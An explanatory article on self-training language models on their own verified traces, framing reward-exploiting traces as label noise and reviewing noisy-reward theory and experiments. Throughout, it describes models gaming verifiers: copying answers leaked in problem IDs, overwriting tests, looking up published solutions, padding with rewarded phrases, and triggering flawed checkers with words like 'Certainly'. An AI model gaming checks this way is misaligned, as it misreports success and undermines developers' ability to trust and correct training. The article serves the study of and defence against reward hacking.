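# Treating reward-exploiting traces as label noise in self-training

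## How models are trained on their own successful traces

Self-training is a way to improve a language model using text it wrote. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, keep the attempts that pass, and train the model on those attempts. This means they don't have to pay people to write solutions, and it has become a standard part of building reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

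The check usually covers only the result, so a model can pass it by finding the answer in an accessible file, guessing the right option out of five, or rewriting the tests for its own code. These attempts then enter the training data as successes. Machine-learning researchers have long studied training data with wrong labels, which they call noisy labels, and a cheating success can naturally be seen as another wrong label. Whether their methods still work on such attempts depends on what each method assumes about the errors, which here arise when a model's attempt passes a check of its result.

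### The loop

A *trace* is the full text a model writes for a problem: its reasoning, any actions it takes (running code, opening files) and its final answer. A round of self-training begins by sampling several traces per problem. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the traces differ. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, sampled 100 traces per question at a temperature of 0.7.

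A *verifier*, which can be a program or another model, then accepts or rejects each trace. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the common definition of a correct trace, which requires the final answer to match the known one in mathematics and the code to pass every test case in programming. The *outcome filter* keeps a trace for training only if the verifier accepts its result. An accepted trace is a *genuine trace* if it solved the problem as the designers intended, and an *exploit trace* if it got its result in a way they did not intend.

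Many pipelines filter the accepted traces further. Yuan and colleagues also discarded traces with arithmetic errors and kept only one trace for each distinct list of equations. Their smallest model, LLaMA-7B, produced an average of 53.3 correct traces per question, of which 5.25 were distinct.

Next comes fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative log-likelihood of the kept traces, token by token:

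$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

In this formula, *x* is the problem, *y* is a kept trace of *T* tokens, *D* is the set of kept traces, and *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives each token, given everything before it. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.9, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. Since the sum runs over the whole trace, the model learns the reasoning and the actions along with the answer. The formula doesn't include the verifier's verdict, so an exploit trace that passes the filter counts in the same way as a genuine one.

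The loop then repeats, with the improved model writing the next batch of traces. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) notes that some teams fine-tune the original model afresh on the new traces each round, while others keep training the model from the previous round.

### Four versions of the same idea

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber introduced *expert iteration* in 2017. Adding tree search to the current model creates a slow "expert" that finds better moves than the model would find alone. The model learns to imitate the expert, and adding search to the improved model then creates a stronger expert. Later methods for language models keep this alternation but mostly replace the search with plain sampling and a filter.

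Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to written reasoning in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner). They generated one trace per problem, choosing the most likely token at each step, and fine-tuned the original model on the traces with correct answers. With GPT-J, a model of 6 billion parameters, the method reached 72.5% on a five-option test of common sense, against 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned on answers without reasoning. They acknowledged that tasks where a guess is often right yield many poor rationales. In a further step, called rationalization, they put the correct answer in the prompt for problems the model had failed and had it try again. They left this hint out of the training data, as if the model had solved the problems unaided.

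Yuan and colleagues called their version *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*, or RFT. They fine-tuned a model on human solutions, sampled many traces from it, added the distinct correct ones to the human data and fine-tuned again, stopping after this single round. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, and to 49.3% with traces pooled from several models. The 33-billion-parameter model didn't improve, because although it answered the training questions correctly almost every time, it produced only 2.78 distinct traces per question, which added little new training data.

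*ReST-EM* runs a sample-and-filter round several times and goes back to the original model for each fine-tuning. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, derived it from expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating a target distribution and fitting a model to it. If *r* is the reward (1 for an accepted trace, 0 otherwise), the target in each round is

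$$q(y \mid x) \propto r(x,y)\,p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

which is the model's own distribution with the rejected traces cut out. Whatever mixture of genuine and exploit traces the model produces among its accepted traces therefore goes into the target unchanged. Singh and colleagues left out rationalization, because in early experiments it substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer and incorrect reasoning. They also saw diminishing gains after a couple of rounds.

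Reinforcement learning now produces the top reasoning models, but their training also includes self-training stages. Koh and colleagues list several examples from 2025. Kimi k1.5 used STaR to enlarge its fine-tuning data, and both it and DeepSeek-R1 included a STaR stage to deal with reasoning that mixed languages or ran too long. DeepSeek-GRM, a model that scores the outputs of other models, started its training with a modified STaR. The approach was still in use in September 2026, when *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* applied RFT to a model's own correct traces. Training on all eligible traces gave 60.1% accuracy on easy and medium problems with one random seed and 55.7% with another, so small differences between filters may be due to the seed.

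### Where the filter fits in reinforcement learning

The outcome filter throws rejected traces away. Reinforcement learning can use them too, and the version that matters most here is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of *G* traces and gives each a reward *r*<sub>i</sub>. It then computes an advantage, a measure of how much better a trace did than the rest of its group:

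$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the trace receives that advantage. Training makes tokens more likely if their trace has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. The algorithm limits how far one update can go and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model. If the verifier accepts two traces out of ten, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each accepted trace gets an advantage of +2 and each rejected trace gets −0.5.

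Leaving aside those limits and the penalty, *DeepSeekMath* shows that both methods follow one gradient formula, in which a weight *w* multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} w(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

In GRPO, the weight is the advantage. The outcome filter is the special case of the formula where the weight is instead 1 for accepted traces and 0 for rejected ones. This is the same as fine-tuning on the accepted traces, apart from the division by trace length |*y*|. Zelikman and colleagues had made the same connection for STaR, where a factor of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise removes the gradient of every failed trace.

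The choice of weights affects results. *DeepSeekMath* compared the methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and two mathematics benchmarks. Filtering with fresh traces from the current model beat filtering with traces from the starting model, mainly late in training, and GRPO did better still. But all of these methods give an accepted exploit a positive weight. *DeepSeekMath* states that these algorithms all treat the reward signal as fully reliable, although about 20% of the annotations are wrong even in PRM800K, a dataset of reasoning steps that trained annotators marked carefully. It calls for algorithms that work despite noisy rewards.

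### The ordinary problem of noisy labels

In the ordinary noisy-label setting, the dataset is fixed before training starts. Suppose a team has 50,000 photographs and has paid people to name the animal in each. Some of the names are wrong, and nobody knows which. The team uses this data to train a classifier, a model that assigns each photograph to one of the listed animals, and judges it by how well it predicts the true animal in new photographs. The training data consists of pairs (*x*, *ỹ*) of an example and a recorded label, while the goal is to predict the true label *y*. To handle the noise, the team might estimate how often people confuse wolves with dogs and correct the loss accordingly, or it might leave out photographs whose labels look wrong.

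In self-training, the trace takes the place of the photograph given to an image classifier, the verifier's verdict is the recorded label, and the verdict the designers would have wanted is the true label. An exploit trace therefore has the recorded label "correct" and the true label "incorrect". Unlike an image classifier, the model in self-training produces the examples it learns from. The outcome filter also removes every example recorded as "incorrect", so all the remaining data have the same label.

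### An invented pool of traces

In a hypothetical example, a model writes 10,000 traces, 8,000 on easy problems and 2,000 on hard ones. The verifier accepts every exploit, 60% of the honest attempts on easy problems, and 5% of the honest attempts on hard problems. All of the accepted honest attempts are genuine traces.

| Problems (invented figures) | Traces | Exploits | Honest attempts | Honest attempts accepted | Traces kept | Exploits among kept |
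|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8,000 | 100 | 7,900 | 4,740 | 4,840 | 2.1% |
| Hard | 2,000 | 300 | 1,700 | 85 | 385 | 78% |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 9,600 | 4,825 | 5,225 | 7.7% |

The *contamination rate* is the share of kept traces that are exploits. If a fraction *e* of all traces are exploits and honest attempts pass with probability *a*, the rate is *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)*a*). The filter removes failed honest attempts but no exploits, so it always raises the exploits' share, and the increase is largest where honest attempts rarely pass. Over the whole pool, the share rises from 4% to 7.7%. On the hard problems, it rises from 15% to 78% (300 of the 385 kept traces), so that part of the dataset is much less clean than the overall rate suggests.

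Common refinements of the loop can raise the share of flawed traces in the training data. Koh and colleagues found that STaR trains repeatedly on problems the model already solves. On one science test, easy problems entered training 10 to 13 times in ten rounds, and hard ones once or twice. A developer could correct this imbalance by giving hard problems more weight, but in the invented pool, cutting the easy traces to 385 to match the hard ones would raise the contamination rate to 40%. Koh and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. When they favoured harder problems, the rate of flawed reasoning behind correct answers, as judged by GPT-4o on samples of 100 traces, rose by 9% on average over four datasets. They added a correction that brings easier problems back in while the model is weak.

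GRPO also gives more weight to accepted traces on hard problems, where most of them are exploits. If every group had the average acceptance rate of the easy or hard problems in the pool, according to its difficulty, an accepted trace would get an advantage of about 0.8 on an easy problem and 2.0 on a hard one.

### How often current models cheat

The pool's starting figure of 4% is within the range of current models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from the same tests of 4.1% for Anthropic's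 Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of any model. The uncertainty is large, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. These rates are also for finished models on Gray Swan's tasks, and the rate during a training run will depend on the training problems and how easily their verifiers can be exploited.

Gray Swan's figures, like the pool's 4%, are shares of all runs. The contamination rate is the share of successes that involved cheating, which the security firm Dreadnode measured in an audit. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks. Under the baseline prompt, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating, mostly by means such as searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. Excluding the cheated passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. An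 earlier audit found cheating in only 3.4% of successful traces. The invented pool's contamination rate of 7.7% lies between the rates found in the two audits.

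## What is mislabelled when an exploit reaches the right answer

A photograph of a wolf labelled "dog" can be corrected by changing one word. An accepted trace is harder to correct because its verdict, its text and its final answer could each count as its label. An exploit trace can have the right final answer and still be mislabelled in its verdict and text.

The *verdict* is the verifier's "accept", which applies to the whole trace. The *text* of the trace serves as the problem's label during fine-tuning, where the problem is the input and every token of the trace is a target. The *final answer* is the number, letter or program that the verifier checks.

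Suppose a geometry problem has the answer 6, and the problem's ID number contains that answer. The model takes the 6 from the ID, writes some algebra that leads nowhere, and answers 6. The final answer is right, so rechecking the answer key would not reveal an error. But the verdict that the model succeeded is wrong if the designers wanted it to solve the problem. The text is also a bad training target because it teaches the model to write algebra that leads nowhere.

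Answer keys do contain errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for AI models, and judged 16 of the reference answers to be incorrect or unphysical. When the reference answer is wrong, a trace can pass by repeating the mistake or fail by getting the physics right. This is a familiar kind of label noise, and correcting the key removes it.

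The three kinds of error also need different repairs. A team can change a wrong verdict from "accept" to "reject" and replace a wrong answer with the right one. A bad text has no single right replacement, since a problem may have thousands of valid solutions and the model may not have written any of them. Rejecting the trace keeps the bad text out of training but doesn't supply a valid solution to train on instead.

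### The intended reward is a choice

To call a verdict wrong, one needs a verdict to compare it with. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, write *r*\* for the reward the designer intends and *r̃* for the reward the verifier gives. A *false positive* is a trace with *r̃* = 1 and *r*\* = 0, and a *false negative* is the reverse. The two error rates are

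$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

Designers usually intend to reward a correct final answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is "already a choice". If *r*\* is the correctness of the answer, the trace with the leaked 6 is a true positive and the dataset has no noise, but if *r*\* also requires valid reasoning, it is a false positive.

Whether a trace is mislabelled depends on what the designers want from the model, unlike the label "wolf" on a photograph of a wolf, which is correct regardless of the labelling team's goals. Two teams with identical traces but different goals can therefore both be right to report different contamination rates. Any estimate of the noise in self-training data needs a statement of what the designers intended, and much of the disagreement between published rates comes from differences in that intent.

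### Why filtered data has errors in one direction only

A verifier produces both false positives and false negatives. Because the outcome filter keeps only the traces the verifier accepts, the false positives enter the training set and the false negatives become missing data.

Many correct responses can be lost. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, most often rejected over differences in language, formatting or notation. The losses can also be greater on harder problems. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct responses on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest quarter.

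Missing genuine traces make the remaining data dirtier. Let *p* be the share of sampled traces that deserve acceptance. If all the false positives are exploits, the contamination rate is

$$c = \frac{(1-p)\,\rho^+}{(1-p)\,\rho^+ + p\,(1-\rho^-)}$$

so *c* rises with the false-negative rate even though no false negative enters the data. The invented pool of the previous section had 400 exploits and 4,825 genuine traces, a contamination rate of 7.7%. If the verifier had wrongly rejected a fifth of those genuine traces, 3,860 would remain and the rate would be 9.4%. Losses concentrated on hard problems would do more damage, because genuine traces are already scarce there.

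Label noise is limited to false positives only when an outcome filter discards the rejected traces. GRPO also trains on rejected traces, so a false negative can make the model less likely to produce a good solution.

### Five hard cases

The three meanings of "label" come apart in different ways for different traces.

| Accepted trace | Verdict | Text as a target | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
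| Answer leaked through a problem ID | Wrong | Usually bad | Right |
| Lucky guess on a multiple-choice item | Wrong if reasoning matters | Bad | Right |
| Overwritten test | Wrong | Bad | Usually wrong |
| Wrong step, later corrected | Right | Bad in places | Right |
| Correct proof with an irrelevant gap | Right, unless the standard is full rigour | Good | Right |

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, created the leaked-answer case by hiding the correct answer to mathematics problems in a problem ID. In one example, the model answered 6 with plausible reasoning that never mentioned the ID, but answered 5 without the leak. They classify a trace as hacking if the model succeeds with a true hint and fails with a false one. This tests what the answer depended on without reading the text, so a trace could in principle contain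 a flawless derivation and still count as hacking. Its verdict would be wrong even though its text looked like a good training target. However, even honest traces can sometimes teach a model to hack.

To study lucky guesses, they used AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions from a law-school admission test. Nothing leaks here, so they had GPT-5 judge whether the reasoning was consistent with the correct solution. The verdict on a lucky guess is right if only the chosen letter matters, but the text is still a bad target, because reasoning that amounts to a guess among five options will fail on about four out of five new problems.

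An overwritten test is the closest of the five to a mislabelled photograph, since the program usually doesn't work and everything about the trace is wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up doing so in 99.9% of cases, and only 1.2% of its programs solved the problem. If a model overwrites the tests but also writes a working program, the final answer is right, and the verdict is wrong only if the designers object to the tampering itself, as most would.

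A trace that makes a mistake and then corrects it can be partly bad, because training on it makes both the mistake and the correction more likely. A developer might regard the mistaken lines as noise, or might want the model to learn how to catch its own errors. Human annotators have trouble with this case too. Yeadon and colleagues decided to allow trying an approach and dropping it, but to count any false claim made along the way as an error. In their pilot study, exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement discussed.

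The proof with an irrelevant gap is noise only by a strict standard, and researchers have used both strict and lenient ones:

- Yeadon and colleagues don't count an omitted proof as an error merely because the justification is incomplete.
- Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, count a leap over essential steps but let annotators ignore minor errors that don't affect the answer.
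- *Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives its judge model a stricter rule: one invalid or unsupported step makes the whole solution flawed.
- Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, count a solution that divides by *x* without checking that *x* isn't zero, even if *x* turns out to be 2. Faults of this type were the most common in their sample, at 34 of 131.

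### Early evidence from tasks where guessing works

STaR rests on an assumption about the text. Zelikman and colleagues assumed that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to incorrect ones. That is a comparison, and it can be true of a dataset made up mostly of bad traces. Suppose a model reasons soundly on a share *s* of problems, and gets all of those right, and otherwise guesses among *k* equally likely answers. The share of its correct answers that are guesses is

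$$\frac{(1-s)/k}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

With *s* = 0.2, guesses make up 67% of the correct answers on true-or-false questions, 44% on questions with five options, and 0.4% on questions with 1,000 possible answers. In all three cases every wrong answer comes from a guess, so the assumption holds, but a filter that relies on it gives clean data only in the last case.

Zelikman and colleagues noted that incorrect working in arithmetic was extremely likely to produce an incorrect sum. On the five-option test of common sense, however, a random choice is right about 20% of the time, and simple heuristics, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, raise that to about 30% without any reasoning. They left open the problem of how to filter out bad reasoning in such tasks.

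They also found that sampling can create the problem in a task that seemed safe. When they raised the temperature to 0.5 or 0.7 to get more training data, correct answers with incorrect reasoning became much more common, the arithmetic working became meaningless, and the resulting models were worse. Yuan and colleagues later improved their models by sampling at 0.7, but they used a stricter filter.

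Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models*, tested directly whether the bad rationales matter. They used PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions, such as whether Sam is a mammal, to be answered from a list of rules about animals or invented creatures. Their tool, LogicGuide, has the model restate the rules in a formal language. A theorem-proving program then works out which inferences follow in one step, and the tool restricts the model's formal inferences to those. The model can still give up partway and guess.

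One experiment ran two rounds of STaR with LLaMA 13B on 200 problems and compared three training sets, each containing only traces with correct final answers. Training on unguided traces gave no meaningful improvement. Training on guided traces, which still included some guesses, raised accuracy on new problems from 72% to 80% after one round. Training only on traces whose answer a tool had certified raised accuracy to up to 86%.

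Every trace in all three sets had the right final answer, so checking the answers would not have distinguished the sets. The comparison between guided and certified traces is the more informative one, because both sets use the same formal style and differ mainly in whether they include accidental successes. The unguided traces differ in both style and soundness. Certification shows only that the conclusion follows from the model's restatement of the rules, and the restatement can be wrong. That rarely mattered in the tests, where guided models formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6% of solutions.

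Unsound traces don't always cancel the benefit of training. In another experiment, Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to logic problems and tested it on ReClor, which contains four-option questions from admission exams. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 58.3% after training on unguided solutions and to 65% after training on guided ones.

### How often correct answers rest on invalid reasoning

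Recent measurements show the effect of small answer sets. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied models that write a critique of two responses and then say which is better. They counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with a human one. The critique was flawed in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of a smaller open model's. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems with open-ended answers, mismatches between answer and reasoning were extremely rare for every model they tested.

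Requiring an open-ended answer protects against blind guessing, but a model may still remember the answer. Mang and colleagues describe "miracle steps", where a solution wanders and then suddenly states the correct result. They had a 4-billion-parameter model answer mathematics problems without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flawed solution. They take this as a sign of memorization from earlier training, though they say the link is only a correlation. A remembered answer works much like one leaked in the prompt, but cleaning the prompts won't remove it because it is stored in the model.

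Wang, Yang and colleagues had people check solutions step by step and found that correct answers more often had flawed reasoning on harder benchmarks. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern during reinforcement learning. Among responses with correct answers, reasoning quality was lower on problems the model had seldom solved at the start, and it stayed low throughout training on problems the paper classes as unlearnable.

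The highest rates of flawed reasoning behind correct answers come from small models and a strict scoring rule. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 traces from three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and counted reasoning as flawed if it scored below 0.8 on the paper's scale. Between 50% and 69% of each model's correct answers had flawed reasoning. On grade-school word problems alone, the rates were 44% to 63%. Those problems are easier than MATH-500, where Wang, Wang and colleagues found almost no mismatch, so difficulty can't explain the gap, which probably comes from the models and the scoring rule.

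Yeadon and colleagues give the most recent figures and show most clearly how much the definition matters. They collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, leaving out multiple-choice items to limit guessing. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a reasoning error. But in eight of these the error was in an exploratory branch or was repaired before the end, in seven it concerned a side claim, and in seven it was a calculation slip that didn't change the answer. Only two of the 154, about 1%, reached the correct answer by an argument that didn't support it. In one, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, and amplitude is a different quantity from frequency.

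The same 154 traces therefore have a contamination rate of 16% if the designers want every statement to be true, and 1% if they want an argument that supports its conclusion. Both figures are rough, because the human and AI annotations agreed on whether a trace contained an error only 79% of the time, and the lead author settled the labels for 16 of the 24 flawed solutions. Both also reflect ordinary mistakes and luck, since these models, unlike those in Dreadnode's audit, had no reference answer to copy.

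## Random errors and errors a model can learn to trigger

Two verifiers can wrongly accept the same number of traces and still have very different effects on training. Suppose one accepts 5% of wrong answers at random, while the other accepts any trace containing a certain word, which appears in 5% of wrong answers. Their error rates are equal when training starts, but the model can learn to trigger only the second verifier's errors, by writing the word.

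### What an error can depend on

Noise is *class-conditional* if the chance of an error depends only on the true label. For a verifier, this means every trace that should fail has the same chance ρ<sup>+</sup> of passing, and every trace that should pass has the same chance ρ<sup>−</sup> of failing. Noise is *instance-dependent* if the chance also depends on the example, which here means the problem and the trace. A checker that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2" makes instance-dependent errors, and so does a test suite that misses one bug in one programming task.

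An *exploitable false positive* is an instance-dependent error triggered by a feature of the trace that the model can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi add that the model must produce this trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, so the same verifier flaw can be exploitable by one model and harmless with another. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, write that random errors keep the same rates throughout training, while the rates of systematic errors can change because the model may learn to trigger or avoid them.

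Exploit traces could be called "adversarial" in three senses. In the weakest sense, the errors are structured, falling on particular traces instead of spreading evenly, which already breaks any method that assumes class-conditional noise. In a stronger sense, optimization selects the errors, so traces with the trigger become more common as training goes on. In the strongest sense, the model recognizes a route as unintended and takes it anyway. An agent that looks up published solutions, as some did in Dreadnode's audit, may be doing this, though its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it recognized the route as unintended. Optimization can select errors without such recognition, even in a very small model.

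### Why random errors mostly slow learning

The effect of class-conditional noise follows from the two error rates. A trace with intended reward *r*\* = 0 gets an average observed reward of ρ<sup>+</sup>, because it passes only by mistake. A trace with *r*\* = 1 gets 1 − ρ<sup>−</sup>. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

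*J*, known as Youden's index, is the rate at which a verifier accepts traces that should pass minus the rate at which it accepts traces that should fail. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts both kinds at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong traces at a higher rate than right ones.

The term ρ<sup>+</sup> is the same for every trace, so it cancels on average when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, leaving the intended signal multiplied by *J*. GRPO also divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which noise changes too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that a correct trace's expected advantage exceeds an incorrect trace's by *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards.

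In the earlier example of a group with two correct traces out of ten, this gap was 2.5. If both error rates are 20%, *J* is 0.6, the verifier accepts 32% of traces on average, and σ is about 0.47. The expected gap is then about 1.3, which is roughly half as large but still favours the correct traces.

Rad and colleagues turned this into an equation for how a model changes during training. They let *p* be the probability that the model gives an incorrect solution to a problem, and derived, for a simplified version of GRPO with learning rate η:

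$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor other than *J* is positive when *p* is between 0 and 1, so the sign of *J* determines whether *p* rises or falls. If *J* is positive, incorrect solutions die out. If it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, incorrect solutions take over. A smaller positive *J* slows training without changing the outcome, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". They estimate that training with *J* = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps. The equation also implies that a model that never produces a correct solution can't start to learn one, because the right-hand side is zero when *p* = 1.

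Gupta and Joshi tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python programs while corrupting the verdicts to different degrees. Accuracy on validation problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. In a run of limited length, however, slower learning means a lower final score. At *J* = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. False positives therefore did more damage than false negatives at the same *J*. The prediction of an identical endpoint also fails if training penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, because *p* then settles at an intermediate value that depends on *J*.

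The equation uses one false-positive rate for all incorrect solutions. Rad and colleagues note that the error rates may drift as the model changes, in which case the equation gives only the direction at each moment. A verifier's *J* could start close to 1 and become negative.

### Experiments with flipped rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped the rewards on a random share of them, so that every correct attempt at those problems got 0 and every wrong attempt got 1. With 40% of problems flipped, where *J* is only 0.2, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50%, where *J* is zero, training failed.

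Lv and colleagues suggest that the noise did little harm because a trace with a wrong answer can still contain useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using 40 phrases such as "First I need to", at 0.025 per phrase. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, which they take as evidence that the model had mostly learned to reason before this training began. Accuracy then declined as the model learned to exploit the phrase reward. It repeatedly revisited its own reasoning, with enough variation to avoid a penalty for repetition, until it ran out of space before giving an answer.

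Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran similar tests on MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks with three tests each. They explain why flipping a whole group is fairly mild. The flip turns every reward *r* into 1 − *r*, which reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. If this happens with probability *f*, the average advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-f)A + f(-A) = (1-2f)A$$

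This is again the original signal multiplied by *J*, since both error rates equal *f*. For Qwen3 8B, the average validation score stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run at tested flip rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40% and above. The title is stronger than these results can support. At a 20% flip rate, the 95% interval for the difference from the clean run ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, with only 90 validation problems.

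Flipping individual traces did more harm than flipping whole groups. At a rate of 10%, individual flips lowered Qwen3 8B's best score by 3.6 points and group flips by 0.9, although *J* was 0.8 in both cases. A group flip keeps the ranking of the traces or reverses it completely, while individual flips scramble it. Lv and colleagues had argued the opposite, that individual flips would slow training a little and hardly affect the final result. Most of Plesner and colleagues' comparisons between noise types have only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

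Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise every time a problem came up, so no program consistently received the wrong verdict. They state that the experiments don't model persistent blind spots. Real verifiers have such blind spots, and the two runs that replaced the tests with a language model judge are closer to practice. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Exploitation of the judge would produce this pattern, but one run per judge isn't enough to establish that it was the cause.

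### Tolerance depends on the model

Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than Qwen in Lv and colleagues' experiments. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although *J* was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning ability and say that such models are of limited interest. They dismiss the result too quickly, because their explanation doesn't establish how much of Qwen's resilience comes from the reward signal and how much from what Qwen could already do.

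Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. When another team gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model had probably seen much of the test during earlier training, which may explain why random rewards helped it.

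Memorized test questions may not fully explain the results. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards did not help Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, or either model it tested on hard logic problems. It attributes robustness to how well the model already fits the task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced reference answers with each model's own most common wrong answer from 96 samples. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the references were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but generalized worse, a sign that they had fitted the wrong answers.

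A wrong reference of this type harms training more than a random flip does, because the model already tends to write the answer that the reference rewards. In a study by Zhu and Kang that Gupta and Joshi summarize, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all were. So errors that follow the model's own mistakes can lower the final score even without a trigger that works across problems.

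### An experiment with planted triggers

Egashira and colleagues built verifiers with known flaws and studied how models behaved when trained with them. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can compute the exact answers, they could track the *true reward*, the average score from a perfect verifier, alongside the reward the model received. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, generating new problems throughout and having the model attempt each one four times. At the start, about 20% of each model's answers were correct.

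They classified the training runs by the curve of the true reward:

- *Ideal* training is what happens with a verifier that makes practically no errors.
- *Delayed* training stays below the ideal curve for a while but reaches a similar level.
- A *plateau* is an improvement that stops well below the ideal level.
- In a *collapse*, the true reward eventually falls, often to almost nothing.

The table gives the accuracy of the trained models on 500 new problems.

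| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
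| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
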